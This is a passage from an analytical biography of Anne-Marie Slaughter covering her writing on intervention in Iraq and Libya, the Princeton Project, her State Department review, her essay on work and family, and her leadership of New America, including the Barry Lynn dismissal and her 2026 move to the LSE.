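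Slaughter set three tests for the war in advance and then accepted the result, which few supporters of a war do. But a government cannot use these tests when deciding whether to invade, because all three depend on what happens afterward. By December 2004 she had gone back to a stricter rule, under which states that cannot persuade a majority of the Council and avoid a veto should try something else. She made an exception for a veto clearly motivated by "countervailing political interests". This exception is broad, since governments seldom cast a veto for any other reason.

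### "A Duty to Prevent"

Slaughter drew a second lesson from Iraq, that the world should have dealt with Saddam Hussein much earlier. *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) proposed a collective duty to stop certain governments from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. Slaughter wrote it with Lee Feinstein, who was then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. They based this duty on the "responsibility to protect", a principle that an international commission had put forward in 2001. It requires other states to step in when a government cannot or will not protect its own people from mass suffering.

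The duty would cover rulers with no internal checks on their power. Feinstein and Slaughter reasoned that in an open society, opponents and critics can expose a weapons programme and political change can end it, as in South Africa, while in a closed society the world may learn of the danger too late. They complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty starts by treating North Korea as if it were Norway. They wrote that the biggest problem with President Bush's doctrine of pre-emptive war might be that it "does not go far enough", but most of the measures they wanted fell short of war: security guarantees, aid, sanctions on rulers and their families, prosecutions, and the interception of weapons shipments. In Iraq, they would have had the Security Council send large numbers of inspectors and seek to try Saddam Hussein for his crimes of the 1980s.

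Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, had co-chaired the commission that proposed the responsibility to protect, the principle Feinstein and Slaughter borrowed. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) objected that law should judge what governments do, not what they are. His commission had allowed military action only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was under way or about to begin, and he found no comparable limit in their proposal. He also thought Feinstein and Slaughter accepted action without the Security Council too readily. He feared that the responsibility to protect would be "strangled at birth" if governments came to see the two ideas as one.

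Evans was right about the focus on regimes. José Alvarez had already warned that Slaughter's liberal theory might encourage democracies to disregard the law when dealing with outsiders, and Feinstein and Slaughter were now proposing different rules for some of those outsiders. They also exempted China on practical grounds, so the duty would not have applied to all closed societies. In 2006 the Security Council imposed special sanctions on North Korea for testing a nuclear device and on Iran for refusing to stop enriching uranium, not for being closed societies. Still, the North Korean case supports Feinstein and Slaughter on timing, because North Korea already had the bomb by the time the Council had proof of what its government was doing.

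### The Princeton Project and the Concert of Democracies

Slaughter and Ikenberry directed the Princeton Project on National Security, a bipartisan study that involved more than 400 academics, officials and other specialists, according to Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Global reach* (2007). Their final report, *Forging a World of Liberty under Law*, appeared in September 2006. They argued that the United States could no longer build its strategy around one enemy, as it had in the Cold War, because terrorism, nuclear proliferation, pandemics and the rise of China were all serious at once. They said it needed institutions that would be useful against many dangers. They also wanted the United States to look beyond elections and help other governments become accountable to their people and respect their rights.

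The most disputed proposal was a Concert of Democracies. Its members would promise not to use force against one another, to hold regular free elections, to guarantee civil and political rights through independent courts, and to accept the responsibility to protect. Slaughter and Ikenberry wanted to reform the UN first, partly by ending the veto over action in a crisis. If that failed, the Concert itself could authorise the use of force by a supermajority vote.

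John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a similar idea, which he called a League of Democracies. That year Thomas Carothers, a specialist on democracy promotion at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, published the strongest reply, "Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?" He argued that democracies have less in common in foreign policy than the league's supporters assumed. India, Brazil and South Africa are wary of intervention and often side with other developing countries against the West. He also argued that after the Iraq war, much of the world would see an American-sponsored league as a way to bypass the UN, which would damage the cause of democracy it was meant to help.

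The supermajority rule partly addresses this. France, Germany and India all opposed the invasion of Iraq, so a Concert might well have refused to approve it. But a body as divided as the Security Council would be a poor substitute for the Council. In the March 2011 vote on using force in Libya, three of the five countries that abstained were democracies (Brazil, Germany and India), which supports Carothers's argument. Slaughter said in 2009 that all the presidential candidates had used ideas from the Princeton Project, but the Obama administration, which she joined that year, never tried to create a Concert.

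She wrote *The Idea That Is America* (2007) for a wider public. The title comes from a letter by Ian Fishback, an army captain who had protested the abuse of prisoners in Iraq. Slaughter took seven values from American history, including liberty, tolerance and humility, and argued that the country should be held to them abroad as well as at home. Abram Chayes had made a similar argument about Nicaragua.

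### Policy Planning and "civilian power"

In January 2009 Slaughter resigned as dean and took leave from Princeton to become Director of Policy Planning under Hillary Clinton. She was the first woman in the post, according to Princeton University's *Slaughter to lead New America Foundation*. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, had set up the office in 1947. Its director advises the secretary of state but runs no embassies or aid programmes, so the office's influence depends on how far the secretary takes that advice.

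Clinton announced the Quadrennial Diplomacy and Development Review (QDDR) in July 2009, modelling it on the Pentagon's four-yearly defence review. Jacob Lew, a deputy secretary of state, chaired it, with Slaughter and the head of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, as co-chairs.

The review, *Leading Through Civilian Power*, appeared in December 2010. It argued that the United States should use civilian power, the combined work of diplomats, aid workers and experts from other departments, to prevent conflicts and rebuild countries before having to send soldiers. Ambassadors would act like chief executives, directing the staff of every civilian agency in their embassies. The State Department would get new bureaus for energy and for conflict and stabilisation, and a single under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights. USAID would recover its own policy and budget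 offices, hire more experienced staff and rely less on contractors. These proposals follow fairly directly from Slaughter's picture of the disaggregated state, since somebody has to coordinate the agencies' separate dealings abroad.

The department carried out the structural changes quickly. By early 2012 it had opened both bureaus, appointed the new under secretary, upgraded its counterterrorism office to a bureau and named a coordinator for cyber issues. It had less success with changes that required one agency to give up power to another. Under the review, USAID would lead the Global Health Initiative, a large programme against disease, if it met a set of conditions by September 2012. But that July the administration closed the initiative's office and created a new one for health diplomacy at the State Department.

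The State Department's inspector general examined the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations in 2014 and found that some of its own staff, and many people elsewhere in the department, did not understand its mission. They could not agree whether it should coordinate, analyse or run operations, and its work overlapped with that of other offices, including one at USAID. The bureau was the review's main instrument for preventing conflict, so the finding reflects on the review as well as on the bureau's management.

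The department published a second review in 2015 and none since. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID and closed the stabilisation bureau as part of a wider reorganisation. As a result, little of what Slaughter helped to build at the State Department has survived, though this was a political choice and does not prove that the original design was wrong.

### Libya

Slaughter left the State Department in January 2011, at the end of her two-year leave and partly for family reasons. She wrote her articles on Libya afterward, as a Princeton professor and not on the government's behalf.

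The uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began that February. On 13 March *The New York Times* published her article "Fiddling While Libya Burns", in which she called for a no-fly zone and rejected five arguments against one, including that Libya did not matter enough to American interests and that nobody knew who would follow Gaddafi. She gave great weight to the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone. Four days later the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, with no votes against. Slaughter emailed Clinton, who had helped persuade President Obama, to say that she had never been prouder of having worked for her.

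Legally, this was the kind of war she had wanted in place of Iraq. The Council had approved it, the region's organisation had asked for it, and many Libyans in the east welcomed it. On 24 August, as Gaddafi lost control of Tripoli, she published "Why Libya Sceptics Were Proved Badly Wrong" in the *Financial Times*. She argued that if the West had done nothing, Gaddafi would have overrun Benghazi, the centre of the revolt, and the rulers of Syria and Yemen would have crushed their own opponents more vigorously. She accepted that rebuilding Libya would be hard, but thought the argument over intervention was settled.

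It was too early to say so. By 2014 Libya had two rival governments and a second civil war. In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons published its inquiry into the intervention, which contradicts Slaughter on several points. The committee found that the British government had overestimated the threat to civilians and had failed to see how many Islamists were among the rebels. It did not think the evidence showed that Gaddafi would have massacred the people of Benghazi, since his forces had retaken other towns without doing so. It concluded that by the summer of 2011 a limited operation to protect civilians had turned into regime change, without a plan for what would come next.

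The finding on Benghazi is the least certain, because nobody can know what Gaddafi's troops would have done there. He had threatened to show no mercy to those who resisted, and in 2012 a UN commission of inquiry found that his forces had committed crimes against humanity elsewhere in Libya. Slaughter had good reason to take the danger seriously in March. Her August article has held up less well, because the Syrian government escalated its violence despite NATO's intervention in Libya, so the war did not have the deterrent effect she described.

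The lack of planning in Libya is even harder to excuse because Slaughter had identified the same failure in Iraq. In 2004 she wrote that if there is no strategy for the period after the fighting, "then perhaps the shooting shouldn't start in the first place". By that standard, the Libyan intervention should not have gone ahead in the form it did. In 2016 Obama called the failure to plan for the aftermath probably his worst mistake, though he still thought it had been right to intervene.

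Slaughter became more cautious only later. In February 2012, in "How to Halt the Butchery in Syria", she urged foreign governments to arm Syrian opposition fighters to set up "no-kill zones" near the country's borders. The fighters were to use the weapons only for defence, a limit the coalition in Libya had soon exceeded.

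## Work and family, and the leadership of New America

Four months after her article on Syria, Slaughter published "Why Women Still Can't Have It All", the cover story of *The Atlantic* for July/August 2012. The essay made her widely known outside foreign policy. About 725,000 people read it online in the first four days, a record for the magazine. By 2015 it had an estimated 2.7 million views, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is ‘Can women have it all?’ the wrong question?* (2015).

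### "Why Women Still Can't Have It All"

While Slaughter worked at the State Department, she spent five days a week in Washington. Her two sons stayed in Princeton with her husband, Andrew Moravcsik, the political scientist whose liberal theory she had adapted for international law. *Why Women Still Can't Have It All* (Slaughter, 2012) begins with an evening in New York, eighteen months into the job, during the yearly gathering of foreign ministers at the United Nations. At a reception given by the Obamas, she kept thinking about her elder son, who was 14. He was "skipping homework, disrupting classes, failing math", in a passage quoted in ABA Journal's *Ex-Law Prof Concludes Women Can't Have It All*. She had always assumed that she would stay in government as long as her party held power and she loved the work, but she went home as soon as her leave from Princeton ended.

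Slaughter used this experience to question the advice that successful women give younger ones: be committed enough, marry someone who will share the work, and have children at the right time. She was committed, and Moravcsik was doing most of the parenting. She had her sons at about 38 and 40, after establishing herself as a scholar, but they were then reaching their teens just as the best government job of her life came up.

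The main difference between her two jobs was control over her time. As a dean she had worked long hours but could arrange many of them around her family, while in Washington other people set her timetable. She criticised a "time macho" culture in which professionals compete to work the longest. She wanted employers to allow more work from home and schools to match their hours to the working day. She wrote that women could have it all, but not while the American economy and society were organised as they were. She thought the best hope was to put more women in power, and wanted voters to elect a woman president and 50 women senators, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why women still can’t have it all (Atlantic)* (2012).

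Many readers objected that she was writing for an elite. Slaughter had admitted that her essay was for women "privileged enough to have choices in the first place", a phrase quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Why Women Can, and Can’t Have It All* (2012). In Autostraddle's *The Atlantic Tells Us Why Women Can’t “Have It All”*, the reviewer's first instinct was "this was not written for me", and she pointed out that many people had no full-time job or had crushing loans. Slaughter's admission was honest, but it doesn't answer the objection, because her remedy relied on women at the top to improve life for everyone else. Her argument about time would have been a better answer, because a shop worker whose manager changes her shifts at short notice has even less control over her hours than a State Department official.

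Others complained that she had treated a parent's problem as a woman's problem. Joyner (2012) made this argument in *Men Can’t Have It All, Either*, also published in *The Atlantic*. Slaughter had written that fathers love their children as much as mothers do, but seem more willing to put their jobs first. She did not explain how much of this comes from preference and how much from what employers and families expect of men, although her remedies depend on the answer.

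The essay's title caused the most lasting trouble. Before Slaughter wrote it, a colleague had begged her not to, because young women looked up to her. Rebecca Traister argued in *Salon* that feminists should drop the phrase "have it all" because it sets an impossible standard and lets people blame feminism when women miss it. Hillary Clinton told *Marie Claire* that some women were not comfortable with the pace of such jobs, while others managed them with several children. Clinton was describing differences between women, whereas Slaughter had blamed how employers organise work. Emails that the State Department released in 2015 show Slaughter was "devastated" by the remark.

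Slaughter is usually contrasted with Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, who published *Lean In* in March 2013. Sandberg acknowledged that employers discriminate, but she concentrated on what women could do themselves: speak up, seek promotion, insist that their partners share the housework, and not scale back their ambitions years before having children. Slaughter had already criticised this approach in her essay, saying she heard a note of reproach in Sandberg's speeches. She thought that many ambitious women stepped back because their workplaces did not accommodate their families.

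Slaughter's and Sandberg's views were closer than the press suggested. Both expected women leaders to change institutions for other women, so both had to explain how enough women would reach the top before the institutions changed. A woman can use Sandberg's advice immediately, but Slaughter better explained why she might follow all of it and still leave her job.

### *Unfinished Business* and the value of care

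Slaughter answered her critics at length in *Unfinished Business* (2015). She now called her use of the phrase "have it all" a mistake, and she wanted to discuss working mothers of every income. In the book she divides life into competition, in which people pursue their own goals, and care, in which they invest in others. She argues that American society rewards competition and undervalues care, whoever provides it. A lawyer who goes part-time loses her chance of partnership, a poor single mother may lose her job when a child falls ill, and a nursery worker earns little for providing care as a profession.

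This is a better response to the charge of elitism than the essay offered, because the same argument covers both the executive and the nursery worker. It also includes men. Slaughter wanted them to be free to become the "lead parent", as Moravcsik had been, and wanted women to stop treating fathers as assistants who need instructions. Her proposals for government included paid family leave, affordable care for children and the elderly, better pay for carers, and legal protection for part-time workers.

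The economist Claudia Goldin had already published strong evidence for one part of this case. In "A Grand Gender Convergence" (2014), she found that most of the remaining pay gap between American men and women arises within occupations. The gap is large in business, finance and law, where people who work very long hours earn more per hour than those who work fewer. It is small among pharmacists, who can easily take over one another's customers, so working part-time does little to lower their hourly pay. Slaughter had based her criticism of "time macho" culture largely on her own experience and that of her friends, and Goldin's figures show that the problem is general.

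The evidence on public services is less encouraging. Denmark has long offered paid leave and subsidised child care, yet Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2019 that Danish women's earnings fall after their first child and remain about 20 per cent lower than men's in the long run, while fathers' earnings hardly change. Such policies may still make parents' lives much easier, but they evidently do not equalise careers by themselves. This supports Slaughter's view that men have to change too, though governments have least control over that part of her programme.

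### Running New America

Slaughter had been on New America's board for years before she became its president in September 2013. Her predecessor, the journalist Steve Coll, had stepped down on 31 March after five years, according to the Benton Institute's *Anne-Marie Slaughter Named Next President of New America Foundation*. She told colleagues at Princeton that it was time to move "one step closer to putting ideas into action", Princeton Alumni Weekly reported. The job also offered a flexible schedule, one of the reforms she had recommended to others.

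New America then had about 140 staff and fellows and an annual budget of $20 million. In 2024 it had 196 employees and spent $41.3 million. Prices had risen by about a third, so spending grew by roughly half in real terms. The staff figures are harder to compare because the earlier one includes fellows. Revenue in 2024 was $37.2 million, about $4 million less than spending. Charities often record a grant in full when they receive it and spend it over several years, so a one-year gap does not necessarily mean that an organisation is in trouble.

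Slaughter spoke of preparing to "reinvent the think tank and expand nationally" in New America's announcement of Tyra Mariani's appointment as vice president. She had explained the idea in "Rethinking the Think Tank", a 2015 article for *Washington Monthly* with her colleague Ben Scott. They wanted researchers to work with technologists and local groups, test solutions, and carry the successful ones elsewhere, an approach they called "civic enterprise". They thought the traditional practice of publishing research and hoping that officials in Washington would act on it was a poor plan when Congress was deadlocked and much of the most useful experimentation was happening in cities.

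Public interest technology became the clearest example. In this field, engineers, designers and data specialists help governments and charities serve people better. Marina Nitze, a former chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs, worked as a New America fellow with state agencies that took too long to license foster families. Much of the job was finding out which forms and checks were causing the delay, and no new law was necessary. In 2019 New America and the Ford and Hewlett foundations set up a network of 21 universities to train people for such work.

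By 2026, New America's *Events* page listed five areas of work: education and work, democratic futures, global security, technology and democracy, and thriving families. The last reflects Slaughter's interest in care. Its Better Life Lab studies work and family life, and its New Practice Lab helps governments deliver benefits to families.

New America did grow, but a larger budget does not prove greater influence, and most accounts of its successes come from the organization itself. Projects like the one on foster care are easier to judge than policy papers, because an outsider can check whether families get their licences sooner. They also cost more, because staff have to stay on to carry them out. The added expense made donors more important to Slaughter's plans, and her relations with one donor led to the worst crisis of her time there.

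### Google and Open Markets

Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, chaired New America's board when it appointed Slaughter, and he publicly praised the choice. Reihan Salam and Jonathan Soros succeeded him as co-chairs in May 2016 (New America, 2016). Google and the Schmidt family's foundation had together given $21 million since 1999, according to The Hill's *Google critic fired from think tank funded by company*. That averages little more than $1 million a year, so Citi FM (2017) cannot be right that New America got most of its funding from Google, though the money is still enough to pay for a whole programme.

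New America's Open Markets programme studied monopoly. Its director, Barry Lynn, argued that Google, Amazon and other large companies had become a danger to competition and democracy. In June 2016, as Lynn prepared a conference on the subject, Slaughter emailed him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. She asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

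On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, about $2.7 billion, for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a short statement congratulating the Commission, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Academic Dismissed From Think Tank After Criticizing Megadonor Google* reproduces. Lynn also urged American authorities to take similar action. *The New York Times* later reported that Schmidt had told Slaughter he was unhappy with the statement. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a short time later.

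A couple of days later Slaughter called Lynn to her office. In an email quoted in the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, she told him it was time for his group and the think tank "to part ways". The decision affected his whole team of nearly ten employees and unpaid fellows. She wrote that it was "in no way based on the content of your work", but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". The two sides spent the next two months discussing how the group might leave. On 30 August the *Times* published the story, and New America dismissed Lynn.

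Lynn said that he and his team lost their jobs because of pressure from Google (Fox News, 2017). His colleague Sarah Miller supported him in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) and described what Schmidt had supposedly told Slaughter he was prepared to do. Miller heard this from Lynn, who heard it from Slaughter, so it is weak evidence of what Schmidt said. Google replied that it funded many groups and respected their independence even when it disagreed with them.

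Slaughter denied acting under pressure from Google and said that Lynn had "repeatedly violated the standards of honesty and good faith with his colleagues". She first called the *Times* story false, then wrote on Twitter that its facts were "largely right" but its interpretation wrong. Soros wrote in a letter that Google had not tried to interfere with the group's research or threatened to withdraw its money. As the board's co-chair, he was well placed to know this but also had an interest in protecting New America's reputation.

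Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote in a letter that no donor or manager had ever tried to influence their own work. This is evidence against the idea that New America routinely censored its scholars, although probably few of the fellows had written about a major donor as Lynn did. They also said they were "troubled by the initial lack of transparency" from its leaders and remained deeply concerned about what had happened.

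The emails show that Slaughter had worried for at least a year about the effect of Lynn's work on funding, and that she thought he was endangering the whole organisation. They also show that she decided to remove him within days of the statement on the fine, although the public did not hear of the decision until August. But the published passages contain no threat from Google or Schmidt. They also do not settle whether Lynn had misled his colleagues, since New America did not publish evidence for that accusation.

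Slaughter's claim that the content of Lynn's work played no part in her decision is hard to accept in full. If he was putting Google's funding at risk, he was doing so through what he wrote about Google. She could fairly have asked him to warn colleagues before he published, and a director who refused might deserve dismissal anywhere. But concern about a donor was at least part of the background to her decision, whether or not the donor asked for anything. A think tank can lose some of its independence just because its managers expect a funder to be angry.

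Lynn took his team with him and founded the Open Markets Institute. Morris (2017), in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*, called him a canny publicist and perhaps also a principled crusader. One member of the team, Lina Khan, chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025. In 2024 the European Union's highest court upheld the fine that Lynn had praised, and an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. These rulings support much of what he had argued about Google, but they do not confirm his account of why he lost his job.

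### *Renewal*

Slaughter returned to the crisis in *Renewal* (2021), which is partly memoir and partly an argument about the United States. She accepts that she handled the affair badly, but not that Google dictated her decision. Her main lesson for leaders is to "run toward the criticism" by asking colleagues what they think has gone wrong and listening without preparing a defence. Her college friends remembered her surprise when anyone disagreed with her, so this was a considerable change.

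She also writes about sharing power, and by then her own title had changed from president and chief executive, which she held until 2018, to chief executive alone. Mariani became president, and Paul Butler, who had worked in media and consulting, took over the post in February 2021, as New America (2021) announced.

The rest of the book applies the same approach to the country. Slaughter argues that Americans have to face the history of slavery and racism honestly before they can renew the promises of the Declaration of Independence, and she looks ahead to the Declaration's 250th anniversary in 2026. She recommends replacing rugged individualism with "rugged interdependence", in which people become stronger by relying on one another. This is similar to her argument about care and her earlier argument that states gain power through their connections.

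The weak point of *Renewal* is its comparison between a person and a country. A chief executive can admit a mistake and her staff will know what she means, but Americans disagree about what their country did wrong and who should answer for it, so they need more than a call for honesty to decide what to do next. The book is more useful as an account of leadership, though Slaughter is franker about how she treated people during the crisis than about how much donors should count in such a decision.

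### The move to London

On 22 April 2026 New America announced that Slaughter would step down as chief executive on 30 June. She became a senior advisor the next day. Butler has taken over as interim chief executive, and as of December 2026 New America has not named a permanent successor.

The London School of Economics announced her appointment to lead its School of Public Policy on the same day as New America's news. The school was founded in 2018 and, according to LSE, had nearly 450 students of 60 nationalities in 2025–26. Its first dean, Andrés Velasco, a former finance minister of Chile, will continue to teach there. Slaughter said that besides designing solutions, the school had to find out "how to get things done". She had given a similar explanation for her move to New America in 2013. She is due to arrive as a professor in January 2027 and to take full charge of the school in February.
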